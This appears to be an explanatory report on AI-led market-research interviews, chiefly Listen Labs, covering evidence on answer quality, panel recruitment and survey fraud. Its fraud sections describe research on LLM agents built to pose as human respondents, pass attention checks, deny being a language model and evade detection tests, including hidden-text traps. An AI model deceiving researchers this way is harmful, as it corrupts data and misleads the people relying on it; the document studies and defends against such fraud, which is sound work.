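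Another feature estimates emotions from the participant's face, voice and word choice. The company says the feature is based on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, whose best-known list has six basic emotions. Rao's list has eight, including trust and anticipation, and matches the scheme of another psychologist, Robert Plutchik. Either way, the labels call for caution, because a woman who smiles during the trail ad may like it or may feel awkward about watching an ad on camera.

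### From transcripts to findings

Once the interviews come in, a research agent analyzes them. According to ZenML, the agent works from a table with one row per interview and one column per question. To find out how many women objected to the male colleague, it would add a column for that and have small models read all 60 transcripts and fill it in. The agent then writes a report, and can also cut video clips and make slides. A second AI agent checks the report for problems such as claims with no supporting quotation or figure.

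The language model leaves placeholders for the report's numbers, and ordinary software fills them in from the table and updates them as more interviews arrive. This guards against invented percentages, but the wording around a number can go out of date. For example, if the report calls the trail ad the clear winner at 80% and later interviews bring the figure down to 50%, "clear winner" would be wrong, so the system periodically redoes the whole analysis.

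A theme may also go beyond what participants said. If most of the women called the office ad dull and a few complained about the man, a report that they found it sexist would be wrong, even with a real quotation attached. Clients can click through from a finding to the supporting quotation or video. This shows that a participant said it, but not that the view was typical, and the most vivid clip often comes from the person with the strongest opinion. Listen Labs' *Executive summary* page tells clients to check the main claims against the data before they share a report. *Talk to your data*, also from Listen Labs, calls the automated analysis "a starting point, not a final answer" and says clients can rename, merge or split themes.

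Counting how many participants hold an opinion is harder than in a survey. Suppose 14 of the 60 women mention the male colleague. The other 46 may have disliked him too, but the interviewer asked about him only if a participant brought him up. To learn how many disliked him, the client would have to ask everyone the same question.

Even the main result could be inconclusive. If 36 of the 60 women (60%) prefer the trail ad, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so young women in technology as a whole could still be evenly split. That margin also assumes a random sample, and a paid panel isn't one. A study of this size is better for finding reasons, such as the one that might save the office ad, than for determining which ad more people prefer.

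### The store of past interviews

Listen Labs keeps a client's finished studies in a searchable archive. A year later, the headphone maker could ask in plain language what young women have said about its advertising and get an answer with links to the original interviews. The client can also add transcripts and survey results from elsewhere to it, according to the *Self-Serve Guide*.

Combining studies makes it easy to draw false comparisons. The women in one study may have seen both ads while those in another saw only one, or the guides may have defined "technology" differently. Opinions also change, so an answer based mostly on old interviews may describe customers as they were before a price rise or a new competitor. A link to the source helps only if the person asking checks when the interview happened and what the interviewer asked. Listen Labs also uses interviews to build its digital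 twins, or simulated customers.

### Outset and Keplar

The headphone study could run in much the same way on Outset, a rival founded in 2022. Outset's Concept Testing 2.0 lets a client upload several ads, ask the same questions about each and compare the results in one report. Outset lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its suppliers, so it too builds on other companies' models.

The clearest difference is in recruitment. Outset has no panel of its own and finds participants through more than 25 outside services, according to Contrary Research. Listen Labs also claims an advantage in planning, saying that it drafts questions from the brief while researchers on Outset write their own. This claim is weak evidence because it comes from Listen Labs' own comparison with a competitor.

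Keplar, a smaller startup, also has an AI interview customers by voice and turns the conversations into reports.

Academic researchers have also built AI interviewers. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) describes a text version and a voice version, both built largely from existing tools and OpenAI models. *AInterviewer* (2026) presents an open-source interviewer that follows its interview guide strictly but so far works only in text. Both projects are some evidence that the interviewing software itself is easy to copy.

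## Whether AI interviews get good answers

"Good answers" can mean that participants say more, that they are more candid, that the AI probes as well as a trained interviewer, or that the client makes a better decision afterwards. Each needs its own test, because a participant can talk at length and still flatter the client, and a candid answer to the wrong question is of little use.

Researchers have fairly often measured how long answers are and how well the AI probes, but they have measured candor less often and the effect on business decisions hardly at all. Most built their own AI interviewers and asked about politics, money or student life rather than products. *InterviewPlayground* has closer ties to Listen Labs, where two of its authors work, but it tested five academic AI interviewers and no human ones.

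### How much people say

People tell an AI interviewer more than they write in a survey's text boxes. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) asked 466 Americans in August 2024 what made their lives meaningful. They randomly assigned each person to either a typed interview led by OpenAI's GPT-4o or three open questions with text boxes. People wrote an average of 460 words in the interview and 190 in the text boxes.

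Two sociology PhD students then judged 20 pairs of responses, each made up of an interview and a text-box response. They found the interview more informative in 30 of their 40 judgments and the text-box response more informative in only one. Geiecke and Jaravel had paired the responses by length, matching the longest interview with the longest written response, the second longest with the second longest, and so on, so the interview was usually the longer text. Interviews are partly meant to get longer answers, but this comparison can't show that the answers were more informative per word.

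Larger experiments had similar results. For *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,800 people online and found that chatbot follow-ups produced more detailed answers, though participants enjoyed the survey slightly less. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment with 2,243 American adults on immigration and tariffs. A chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions drew out more information than ordinary surveys did.

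The questions may also have changed what people thought, as the paper's title suggests. Geiecke and Jaravel found something similar when 52% of people said after the AI interview that they could clearly identify what gave their lives meaning, compared with 41% of those who had filled in text boxes. Talking a subject through can help people form a view they did not have before, which is a problem for a client who wants to know how ordinary shoppers will react. A woman in the headphone study who has answered four questions about an ad has thought about it far more than someone who sees it once on her phone.

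It is harder for an AI to outdo a human interviewer than a text box. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with either an AI or one of two trained but non-expert people, all using the same guide. The median interview took 28 to 29 minutes with either, but the AI collected 65% more text because it asked more questions, 31 per interview against 14. The human interviewers took about 39 seconds to read an answer and write the next question, and the AI took three.

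The students' individual answers were, if anything, shorter with the AI (112 characters against 150), although the gap could be chance in such a small sample. The AI's advantage therefore came from fast typing. A person speaking aloud doesn't need 39 seconds to ask each question, so the advantage would probably shrink in the spoken interviews that Listen Labs sells.

Participants do say more when they speak than when they type. Alexander Wuttke of LMU Munich, who led the small 2024 comparison of AI and human interviewers described earlier, led a larger follow-up in 2026, also called *AI Conversational Interviewing*. His team assigned 1,039 people in Germany to discuss migration with an AI by voice, by typed chat or by whichever they preferred. People who spoke produced 609 words on average, twice as many as those who typed, and took less time.

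Many of the people assigned to voice gave up, however, and most of those who had a choice picked chat. About 44% of voice users reported trouble giving their answers, against 21% of chat users. The team analyzed 571 people after excluding those who dropped out and about a quarter whose interviews it could not match to their survey responses. The word counts therefore come from people comfortable enough to finish. A client who offers only voice interviews may get long answers from an unusually talkative group. The voice and chat versions also ran on different models, so speech may not explain the whole difference in word counts.

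### Whether people are more candid

Wahlforss said in the Sequoia Capital podcast that people are more honest with an AI than with a human interviewer because they open up to "a non-judgmental entity that's really interested in you". He also said that when Listen Labs asked the same people the same question twice, their multiple-choice answers were "radically inconsistent", while their answers in AI interviews were much more consistent.

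He gave no figures for that test, and consistent answers are not necessarily honest. Someone who exaggerates how often they go to the gym may do so both times. The test also compared the AI interview with a multiple-choice survey, so it doesn't show how AI interviewers compare with human ones.

Honesty is hard to measure because researchers seldom know the true answer. They can sometimes check what people say against records. More often they count embarrassing admissions, assuming that few people invent them, or ask participants how honest they were.

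The best-known evidence for Wahlforss's claim is a 2014 experiment at the University of Southern California, which predates today's chatbots. *Customers Confess to AI What They Would Never Tell Your Team*, an article on the trade site CXM, describes the study. Researchers used the same virtual interviewer for everyone but told some participants that a person controlled it and others that it ran by itself. Those who believed they were talking to a computer worried less about being judged, and observers rated them as more honest about their symptoms. The article also cites a 2024 review, which found that people tend to disclose more to conversational software than to humans or online forms.

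This may apply only partly to Listen Labs, because its participants are on video and clients can watch the recordings. People who know that a marketing team may see their faces have less reason to feel unobserved than the participants in 2014 did, although they may forget about the recording once the conversation gets going.

Later studies mostly measured how comfortable people were with an AI interviewer. After Geiecke and Jaravel's AI interviews on the meaning of life, 43% of participants said they would choose an AI again over a human, 19% would choose a human and 38% did not mind. Some said they had felt free to speak without being judged. The same researchers had an AI interview 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and some of them said this too. In Chopra and Haaland's *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI* (2023), an AI interviewed 381 people about why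 they did not own stocks, and a majority said they preferred it to a human interviewer.

The people in Geiecke and Jaravel's study had just finished an AI interview and had no human interview to compare it with. In Wuttke's 2024 experiment, *AI Conversational Interviewing*, students rated the human interviews more interesting, averaging 3.9 against 2.5 for the AI interviews. That study had only 11 interviews and used a model from early 2024. In the much larger 2026 study, people found the AI interview more engaging than a standard survey, yet many said they would rather take the survey next time. This preference was strongest among those who had used chat, where typing long answers is tiring.

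Wahlforss also cited people's willingness to accept less money for AI interviews as evidence that they like them, but he said this is mostly because they can take part whenever it suits them.

In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with an AI as with a person. But the researchers called only people who had not opted out of automated surveys, which left out many of those most likely to object.

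Feeling comfortable can also lead people to put less effort into their answers. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI interview 15 students aloud about their use of AI tools. A researcher then asked the students about the experience. Five said they had felt more comfortable or more willing to share, but one said they "didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into every answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that without a human listener, people worry less about being judged but also feel less obliged to explain themselves.

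In the experiment by Guven and colleagues, five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI used a button to skip questions, 22 times in all, and none of the 21 interviewed by a person did. The students may have found it less awkward to refuse a machine, or they may have tired of the AI's many follow-ups. Clients learn very little from a skipped question, though it is better than an invented answer.

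Others avoided telling the interviewer that they were uncomfortable. When the AI interviewers in *InterviewPlayground* asked about sensitive subjects such as discrimination, reserved participants often reported the question with a button or left a note in the survey afterwards. Pressing the button prompted the AI to change its line of questioning, but the notes came too late to affect the interview.

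Some evidence also suggests that people are not more honest simply because they can't see a human interviewer. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* compared 152 online interviews and found no significant difference between formats in how honest participants said they had been. Participants admitted withholding information in 16% of the interviews. This is only weak evidence against Wahlforss's claim, because none of the formats used an AI interviewer and people who hide things may also overstate their honesty.

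Being more open can be bad for participants. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of 188 people, treats oversharing with interview chatbots as a privacy problem and tests tools that help people remove personal details they have already shared.

Together, these studies make Wahlforss's claim plausible for embarrassing subjects such as illness or debt. Most people have little to hide about products such as headphones, so the likelier problem in product research is politeness. Participants may not want to criticize a product in front of someone who seems to care about it. An AI interviewer might reduce that politeness, but none of these studies tested this.

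### Whether the AI probes as well as a person

Geiecke and Jaravel ran the most direct comparison with skilled interviewers. In June and July 2025, four people who had or were finishing PhDs interviewed participants face to face or by text chat, while GPT-4o models interviewed others by voice or text. Eight sociology PhD students then graded the transcripts without knowing which kind of interview each came from. They scored the interviewer in each transcript twice, once against what an expert could have done by text chat and once against what an expert could have done face to face. Scores ran from 1 to 5, where 3 meant an average human expert and 5 the best.

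| Interview | Grade against an expert using text chat | Grade against an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, by voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, by text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, by text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The AI did about as well by voice as the human interviewers did face to face. Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades, so a gap of two or three tenths of a point could easily be chance. The graders also worked from transcripts, which leave out tone of voice and body language. If an interviewer's smile put a nervous participant at ease, the graders could see only its effect on the answers.

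The AI did better with voice than in the researchers' first test, in August 2024. In that test, graders gave AI text interviews an average of 2.95, almost exactly the level of an average expert, and never awarded a 5. In the later test, the AI received some top grades. But the researchers also changed the graders and the scoring instructions when they added voice, so comparing the two tests can't show how much the technology improved.

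Comparisons with less experienced interviewers better reflect what many clients would otherwise get. In Wuttke's very small 2024 experiment, the AI broke the interviewing rules about 72 times per interview and the human students about 64 times. The AI missed follow-ups, while the students often failed to restate an answer to check that they had understood it. Participants gave the AI longer answers (an average of 52 words, against 33 for the students), but raters found the answers to the students more specific (3.6 against 3.1).

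Guven and colleagues also had raters score how specific the students' answers were. Answers scored 3.8 out of 5 with human interviewers and 3.6 with the AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points. The AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own computers, so it is a poor guide to the best commercial systems. It also malfunctioned on the first day, repeating questions and once producing long irrelevant passages. The researchers fixed the system and excluded that day's four AI interviews from the published results.

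*MimiTalk* (2025) reports a much more favorable result, with AI interviews richer in information and more coherent than human ones. It compared 121 AI interviews with 1,271 human interviews from an existing collection of media transcripts. But media interviewers have different aims from researchers, and participants were not randomly assigned, so the difference may have little to do with AI. In a smaller part of the study, with 10 researchers, the AI drew more candid answers on subjects such as academic integrity, while human interviewers were better at picking up emotion and cultural context.

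Zhang and colleagues had an OpenAI voice model from June 2025 conduct interviews using a simple set of instructions, then classified all 428 of its turns. Only 21 turns (4.9%) were purely requests for more detail or an example. In 116 turns, the model only acknowledged the answer, often with phrases such as "wow, that's interesting", which participants found hollow. They responded better when it paraphrased what they had said.

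The interviewer was also instructed to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of its turns with questions contained two or more. Participants often answered the first question and forgot the rest. Some of those bundled questions may also have asked for more detail, so the 4.9% figure may understate how often it probed. The study had no human interviewer for comparison. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used light instructions to see how the model behaved by default, so a company that sells interviews should be able to get better results.

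*InterviewPlayground* shows how much the instructions and surrounding software matter. All five of its interviewers used the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, but they behaved very differently. LLMRoleplay worked through every topic in the guide, asked for specific examples and moved on when it had enough. InterviewGPT kept repeating itself when it did not get a sufficient answer. One participant told it, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question." Repetition was the most common cause of poor experiences across the study.

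A newer model does not automatically fix such problems. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the main part of Wuttke's 2026 study, and his team tried it with the instructions written for GPT-4o. GPT-5 asked too many follow-ups, which made the interviews long and unfocused, so the team went back to GPT-4o. Better instructions might well have solved this, but a company such as Listen Labs needs to retest its interviewer whenever it changes the underlying model.

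Even the 2026 papers mostly tested small models or models from 2024 and 2025, so the systems now on sale may probe better than these results suggest. Listen Labs' own tests could help show how well current systems interview if the company published them and had human interviewers take them too.

### Anthropic's interview studies

Anthropic, a Listen Labs customer, has made the largest known use of AI interviewing. In March 2026, it reported using its own AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries and 70 languages about their visions for AI, according to Social Science Space's *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* (2026). Anthropic had earlier used AI to interview 1,250 professionals.

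One interviewer working full-time would have needed about 20 years to do the 81,000 interviews, at half an hour each. Anthropic called the project "the largest and most multilingual qualitative study" ever done. Some qualitative researchers dispute that description. Social Science Space points out that "qualitative" refers to a study's purpose as well as its type of data, and that the purpose is to understand people's lived experience. Tens of thousands of transcripts do not guarantee that anyone has understood that experience, particularly if software also reads and summarizes them.

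Interviewing more people also doesn't correct for who agreed to take part. People willing to discuss AI with an AI probably like the technology more than those who decline, and interviewing more of them would only measure that group's views more precisely. Similarly, a Listen Labs client who interviews 1,000 people instead of 60 can more easily find rare complaints and compare subgroups, but any bias in recruitment remains.

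### Whether clients make better decisions

An interview is worth paying for only if it leads the client to a better product, ad or price than it would have chosen anyway. The academic studies don't test this. Chopra and Haaland come closest, because they checked whether people's answers to the AI were related to their behavior.

Many interviewees believed that investing in stocks requires a lot of knowledge and time to pick the right ones. In a separate large survey, stock owners and non-owners differed systematically in how strongly they held this belief. The content of the interviews also predicted choices that participants reported in a follow-up survey months later. The interviews had therefore picked up something real about people's reasons, but the study did not test whether a bank could use those reasons to sell more investments.

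Listen Labs relies on customer stories instead. Wahlforss told Sequoia Capital that Chubbies learned from interviews that one of its shirt materials was uncomfortable against chest hair. It changed the shirt, which he said became "radically more comfortable". Manscaped, which sells men's grooming products, changed its Super Bowl ad after a Listen Labs study. Wahlforss also said that ads that drew enthusiastic reactions in interviews later performed better on Meta and LinkedIn.

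The Chubbies story illustrates what an open interview can do, since few people would think to ask about chest hair in a survey. His accounts of larger customers were less specific about results. He used Sweetgreen to explain why it matters to interview the right people, saying that some customers who eat there every day bring in 80% of its revenue. He said Microsoft spends tens of millions of dollars on focus groups. Listen Labs could speed up that process, which would be useful but could also lead to a bad decision sooner.

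Even detailed success stories can't show that decisions improved overall, because the seller picks which ones to publish. Suppose 100 clients each change a product after a study, and the changes help 50 and hurt the other 50 just as much. The interviews would have been worthless on average, but the seller would still have 50 true success stories. The clients who provide these stories also have little reason to say publicly that they wasted their money.

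The stories also leave out what would have happened without the interviews. Chubbies might have found the same problem by looking at its returns or calling ten customers. Manscaped's original ad might have done better than the one it showed, but there is no way to check that now.

A fair test would compare decisions made with AI interviews to decisions made without them. The headphone maker could have one team choose and edit an ad using 60 AI interviews, while another team does the same using a cheap survey or a few calls to customers. It would then show each ad to a random part of its audience and compare sales. Luck could decide a single test, so it would take dozens of tests across several companies to learn much. The companies would also need to choose the measure of success beforehand, so nobody could switch from sales to clicks after seeing the results.

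Wahlforss called this kind of randomized comparison, known as an A/B test, "the holy grail" but said it is hard to get right because it needs a very large number of users. That objection is fair for a small brand but less convincing for Listen Labs as a whole, which has hundreds of customers, including some of the world's largest advertisers.

Listen Labs could also publish more of its existing results. Wahlforss said the company tests shirts for Chubbies and checks the results against sales a couple of months later. A full list of those predictions, including the wrong ones, would be much better evidence than the story about chest hair. Readers would still need to compare the list with forecasts by Chubbies' own staff, who may be good at guessing which shirts will sell.

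Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a test of this kind in hiring. They randomly assigned applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The jobs were with 43 client companies, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*. Applicants interviewed by the AI received more job offers, and more of them were still in the job a month later. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*, Jabarian said that random assignment can show an effect that asking people about their use of AI cannot.

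The hiring result does not apply directly to customer research. Job applicants have a strong reason to give full answers because they want the job, and recruiters know roughly what they are looking for. A shopper paid a few dollars to discuss headphones has much less at stake. But the experiment shows researchers can measure how AI interviews affect real decisions in a working business. Jabarian advised companies buying AI to run randomized tests and "stop relying on vendor case studies".

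## Who is interviewed: recruitment and fraud

Clients need to know who took part in their interviews, because even a good interview only provides information about the person interviewed. When Salesforce announced the deal in September, it said Listen Labs' agents could draw on a network of more than 50 million participants, but it did not say where those people come from.

In January, Listen Labs described a "30 million person panel", and Contrary Research still gave that figure in July. By August, Listen Labs claimed 50 million on its home page. To recruit the extra 20 million people itself between January and August, the company would have had to sign up more than 85,000 a day. It could have added them far more easily by connecting to panels that other companies already run.

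### What the 50 million can include

*B2B Research Has a Fraud Problem*, a Listen Labs article about research on business customers, lists six outside panel partners: NewtonX, OfficeHours, User Interviews, Prolific, Respondent and Emporia. The company's Listen Atlas software sends each study to the panels that best suit it. Contrary Research nevertheless calls the panel "proprietary", which suggests that Listen Labs recruited the members and controls access to them. Prolific and User Interviews also supply its rival Outset, so Listen Labs and Outset differ less in recruitment than Contrary's comparison implies.

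Listen Labs may also have a large panel of its own. *Listen Labs Reviews & Product Details*, a page on the software-review site G2, shows a demonstration in which clients can choose the Listen Labs panel, connect another provider or send a link to their own users. Neither Listen Labs nor Salesforce has said how much of the 50 million each source contributes.

Panel companies also count their members differently. Respondent's *Recruit participants for Listen Labs* advertises more than 4.3 million verified participants, while Prolific's *Reach the people your product hasn’t won yet* counts just over 200,000 active ones. If Listen Labs added the totals, a person who belongs to both panels would be counted twice. Many members may also have stopped answering invitations. Wahlforss told Sequoia Capital that people leave panels because they tire of failing ten screenings before earning anything.

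Listen Labs had conducted roughly two million interviews by late October, so at least 96% of the 50 million members of its network had not given one.

The total number of potential participants matters least when a client wants a rare group, such as children's cancer doctors in Japan, because another 20 million ordinary shoppers would not help. For a study of 300 senior cloud-computing executives, Listen Labs got its participants from NewtonX, which specializes in business decision-makers. Listen Labs also has recruiters who search niche online communities for groups that make up less than 1% of the population.

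Clients can instead invite their own customers, whom they already know to be real. Wahlforss said that Listen Labs can connect to a client's CRM system, but that the records are often disorganized and that regulation can get in the way. Google, for instance, can't simply email every Gmail user. A customer list also leaves out people who considered the product but bought something else.

### How participants are paid

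Participants receive a payment for each study they complete. Listen Labs' article gives $20 for a consumer and $200 for an engineering director as examples, though it does not present them as its own rates. When Respondent supplies the participants, it also pays them.

People accept lower pay for AI interviews, which saves the client money but can also change who takes part. A real engineering director may ignore a $50 offer that someone pretending to be one would take.

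Clients pay far more for some specialists. Wahlforss said Listen Labs had charged hundreds of thousands of dollars for studies of 20 doctors in eight countries, which is at least $10,000 per doctor. He did not say how much of that the doctors received.

### Size and representativeness

A sample is representative if its members resemble the client's target group in the ways that affect their answers. A large sample, such as Anthropic's 81,000 interviews, is not representative just because it is large.

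Suppose that 20% of young women in technology run regularly. Of these runners, 70% prefer the headphone maker's trail ad, as do 45% of the other women. The two ads are then tied among all young women in technology. But if the client uses a panel that recruited heavily through a fitness app, so that 60% of its young women in technology are runners, the trail ad wins by 60% to 40%.

If the client interviews 5,000 women from the panel, the margin of error is only about 1.4 percentage points, so the client will be almost certain of a preference that does not exist. If it interviews 300 women drawn at random from the whole group, the margin is nearly 6 points, and the result will probably fall between 44% and 56%. Although much less precise, this result correctly shows that the ads are close.

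The client could correct the larger study by giving runners less weight, but only if it knew that running mattered and how many young women in technology run. Adjusting for age or income would probably not help.

Pollsters who need accurate percentages often use probability panels. They pick people at random, for example from a list of home addresses, and invite them to join. Anyone can apply to join an opt-in panel. Many studies have compared both kinds with reliable outside figures and consistently found probability panels more accurate, according to a session description in USC Dornsife's *CIPHER 2025 Agenda* (2025). Opt-in panels also have more people who take surveys constantly, and *Public opinion trends in American society* warns that these people may differ from everyone else.

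Few companies would pay for a random national sample to choose an ad. They may not need one if they mainly want to find out what people dislike about the ad, since even a skewed panel can turn up the complaint about the male colleague. But treating the share of participants who complained as the share of all customers who would could mislead the client.

In the Sequoia Capital podcast, host Sonya Huang objected that paying people to take surveys already creates a selection bias. Wahlforss replied that people answer more consistently in AI interviews than in multiple-choice surveys, and that Listen Labs compares its results for Chubbies with later sales. Consistent answers do not rule out selection bias, because the runners in the example would consistently prefer the trail ad. The comparison with sales is more relevant, since a badly skewed panel should produce bad forecasts.

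### False profiles and paid "ants"

A fraudulent respondent is a person or program that takes part in a study under false pretences, usually for the payment. Some invent a job or exaggerate a real one, such as a marketing coordinator who claims to be a chief marketing officer. Others open several accounts and answer the same study more than once. Listen Labs says one person may complete 40 studies a month on an ordinary panel.

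Nobody has a reliable figure for how common fraud is, and the following two estimates come from companies that sell protection against it. Listen Labs says in its article that "up to 80% of research is done with fraudulent panels" but admits that the number is "intentionally provocative". Research Defender, a data-quality firm, has estimated that 31% of survey responses are fraudulent before any filtering.

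Much of this fraud is organized. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman found online groups where people trade tips on getting into surveys. Litman also found Facebook posts offering accounts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Many suspected bots turned out to be people abroad with poor English.

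A panel company can also commit the fraud itself. In April 2025, US prosecutors announced charges against eight people over a scheme at two market research firms, Op4G and Slice. According to *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire, senior managers at Op4G decided in 2014 to raise revenue by making up survey data. They and others recruited people they called "ants" to pose as genuine participants for a small fee, and told them how to answer screening questions, how long to spend on each survey and how to hide their locations.

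*Third Man Pleads Guilty* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire, says the firms billed more than $10 million for work that included fraudulent data, and that in later years such data produced about 90% of their revenue. A fourth executive, Frank Nappo, has since pleaded guilty. WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026) reports that investigators allege at least 64 victims, including Google and Seattle Children's Hospital. Prosecutors give 20 years as the maximum penalty, although Listen Labs' article says the case ended in 20-year sentences.

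Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) reports that the firms often mixed false answers with real ones, which made the false ones hard for clients to find. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had been pleased with Op4G's data in 2013 and hired the firm again in 2020. After the indictment, he threw out the newer data and collected it all again. His main findings did not change, though the numbers differed slightly, but he had to repeat the work to know that. A whistleblower inside Op4G exposed the scheme.

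Listen Labs faces a similar risk of fraud whenever a partner supplies its participants. Its own checks add some protection, and video would make it harder for one person to pose as 20 participants. But a supplier could still coach 20 different people to pass the screening.

### AI programs posing as participants

Some fraudulent respondents now use a program to answer for them. The program is meant to pass for a real person, unlike a digital twin, which a client knowingly uses to simulate customers.

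*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), published in the scientific journal *PNAS*, showed how well this can work. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, built a survey-taking program on OpenAI's o4-mini model. The program gave each invented person an age, income, education level and home state, and stored that person's earlier answers. It also imitated human reading times and made occasional typing mistakes.

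The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are meant to catch people who aren't reading carefully. Westwood also gave it tasks that are easy for AI but very hard for people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, and it declined them 97.7% of the time. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17.

A few such answers could change a close result. Westwood looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have been enough to put the other candidate ahead. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost at five cents per answer. A few false answers could also change the result for a client choosing between two almost equally popular ads.

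In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a well-run panel, where a program would need a believable account history and have to avoid detection across many studies. *PNAS* rejected the reply. One of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, so they have an interest in defending such panels, but the distinction between completing a survey and staying in a panel is sound. Westwood also noted that an attacker would need to create accounts and get invited to the survey.

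The best evidence on how often AI agents answer online surveys is *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. They kept the five that caught many agents but hardly any people, then used them on seven online platforms.

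| Source of participants | Share failing at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Participants from Prolific, one of Listen Labs' partners, did not differ significantly from the people tested in person. On the other platforms, some of those who failed may have been real people who looked up or pasted in answers. The suspicious responses also changed the findings. Mechanical Turk participants seemed much more accepting of using AI to complete surveys than the people tested in person, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the responses that failed.

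The tests caught every agent that worked alone and whose designer had not seen the tests. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey and took almost three times as long as a person, to earn $1. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would run it for the money. That conclusion does not apply to the $200 business interview in Listen Labs' example, where a cheat could spend far more than $6.23 and still make a profit.

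Both Westwood and the October study tested written surveys, so their results don't carry over directly to spoken video interviews. Typing rhythm was the most useful of the five tests, and two others hid instructions in invisible text that only a program would read. Neither method works on someone who speaks their answers. But a program in a video interview needs a convincing voice and a moving face, and has to respond without long delays. Understanding the material is easier. Westwood's program could already transcribe a video's sound and describe still images from it, so it could probably have discussed both headphone ads.

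A real person, with a genuine face, voice and identity, can also read out answers that an AI has written. In 2024, 34.3% of participants in a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions, according to a study that Westwood cites. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a continuum from this kind of help to handing the whole study over to a program. A person may let the program do most of the work and step in only when it meets an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

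### Listen Labs' checks

Listen Labs calls its fraud-prevention system Quality Guard. According to the company's *Fraud prevention and quality guard*, the system checks each participant's device, internet address and location before the interview, looks for people using several identities, and limits each person to three studies a month. During the interview, it checks for signs of fraud such as rapid switching between browser tabs. For some business studies, the company also compares the person on video with a LinkedIn profile.

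After the interview, the software scores each answer on qualities such as detail, relevance and repetition. Listen Labs removes interviews that score too low and replaces them free of charge. Its staff review borderline cases, and clients can see the scores. According to Listen Labs' newer *Quality Guard* page, the system also catches AI-generated voices and avatars.

Each check has limits. The three-study cap applies only to Listen Labs, so a participant can still do dozens of studies elsewhere. The cap also depends on Listen Labs recognizing someone who arrives through two partner panels. In Northeastern University's *An interview with Jason Radford*, the researcher explains that internet addresses are a weak clue. His team once received 100 completed surveys from a single address, yet few of them failed its quality checks. People share addresses more often than one might expect, especially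 on mobile networks.

Scoring answers works best for catching people who make no effort. A good language model gives detailed, relevant and varied answers, so it might score higher than an honest shopper who has little to say about headphones. If the system removes too many of these shoppers, the remaining sample will be more talkative than the client's customers. Listen Labs also treats some uses of screen readers as a sign of AI help, although blind people rely on them to use a computer.

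The company's evidence is one result from Emeritus, an online education provider, which reported that about 20% of its survey responses from older panels were fraudulent or poor, and that the share fell to near zero with verified recruitment. Listen Labs doesn't explain who or what judged the new responses. If Quality Guard did, a share near zero would be unsurprising, because it had already removed the responses it flagged as bad.

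Listen Labs does not give error rates for Quality Guard, and no outside group appears to have published a test of it. Such a test could follow the October study, with one group of verified people and one of known impostors, some using AI voices. Tests of similar tools give some reason for caution. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) evaluated trap questions, matching against voter records and automated screening by a leading fraud-detection company, and found that none was an easy fix.

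### How much fraud gets through a filter

If a filter catches 90% of fraudulent applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones, the amount of fraud that remains depends on how much there was at the start.

| Out of 1,000 applicants | If 10% are fraudulent | If 40% are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applicants admitted | 10 | 40 |
| Honest applicants admitted | 855 | 570 |
| Honest applicants rejected | 45 | 30 |
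| Fraudulent share of those admitted | 1.2% | 6.6% |

The filter is equally good in both cases, but fraud among the people admitted rises more than fivefold. In a study of 60 people, fraudulent interviews would increase from about one to four. A company that tested its filter on a panel with little fraud would therefore underestimate the share of fraudulent interviews it would get from a panel with more.

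Fraud is a much bigger problem when a study needs a rare audience. In the headphone study, perhaps 5% of honest applicants work in technology, but every fraudulent one may say they do. If 10% of 1,000 applicants are fraudulent, 45 honest women and 100 impostors pass the screening question. The same filter then admits 43 of the honest women and 10 of the impostors, so 19% of the interviews are fraudulent instead of 1.2%.

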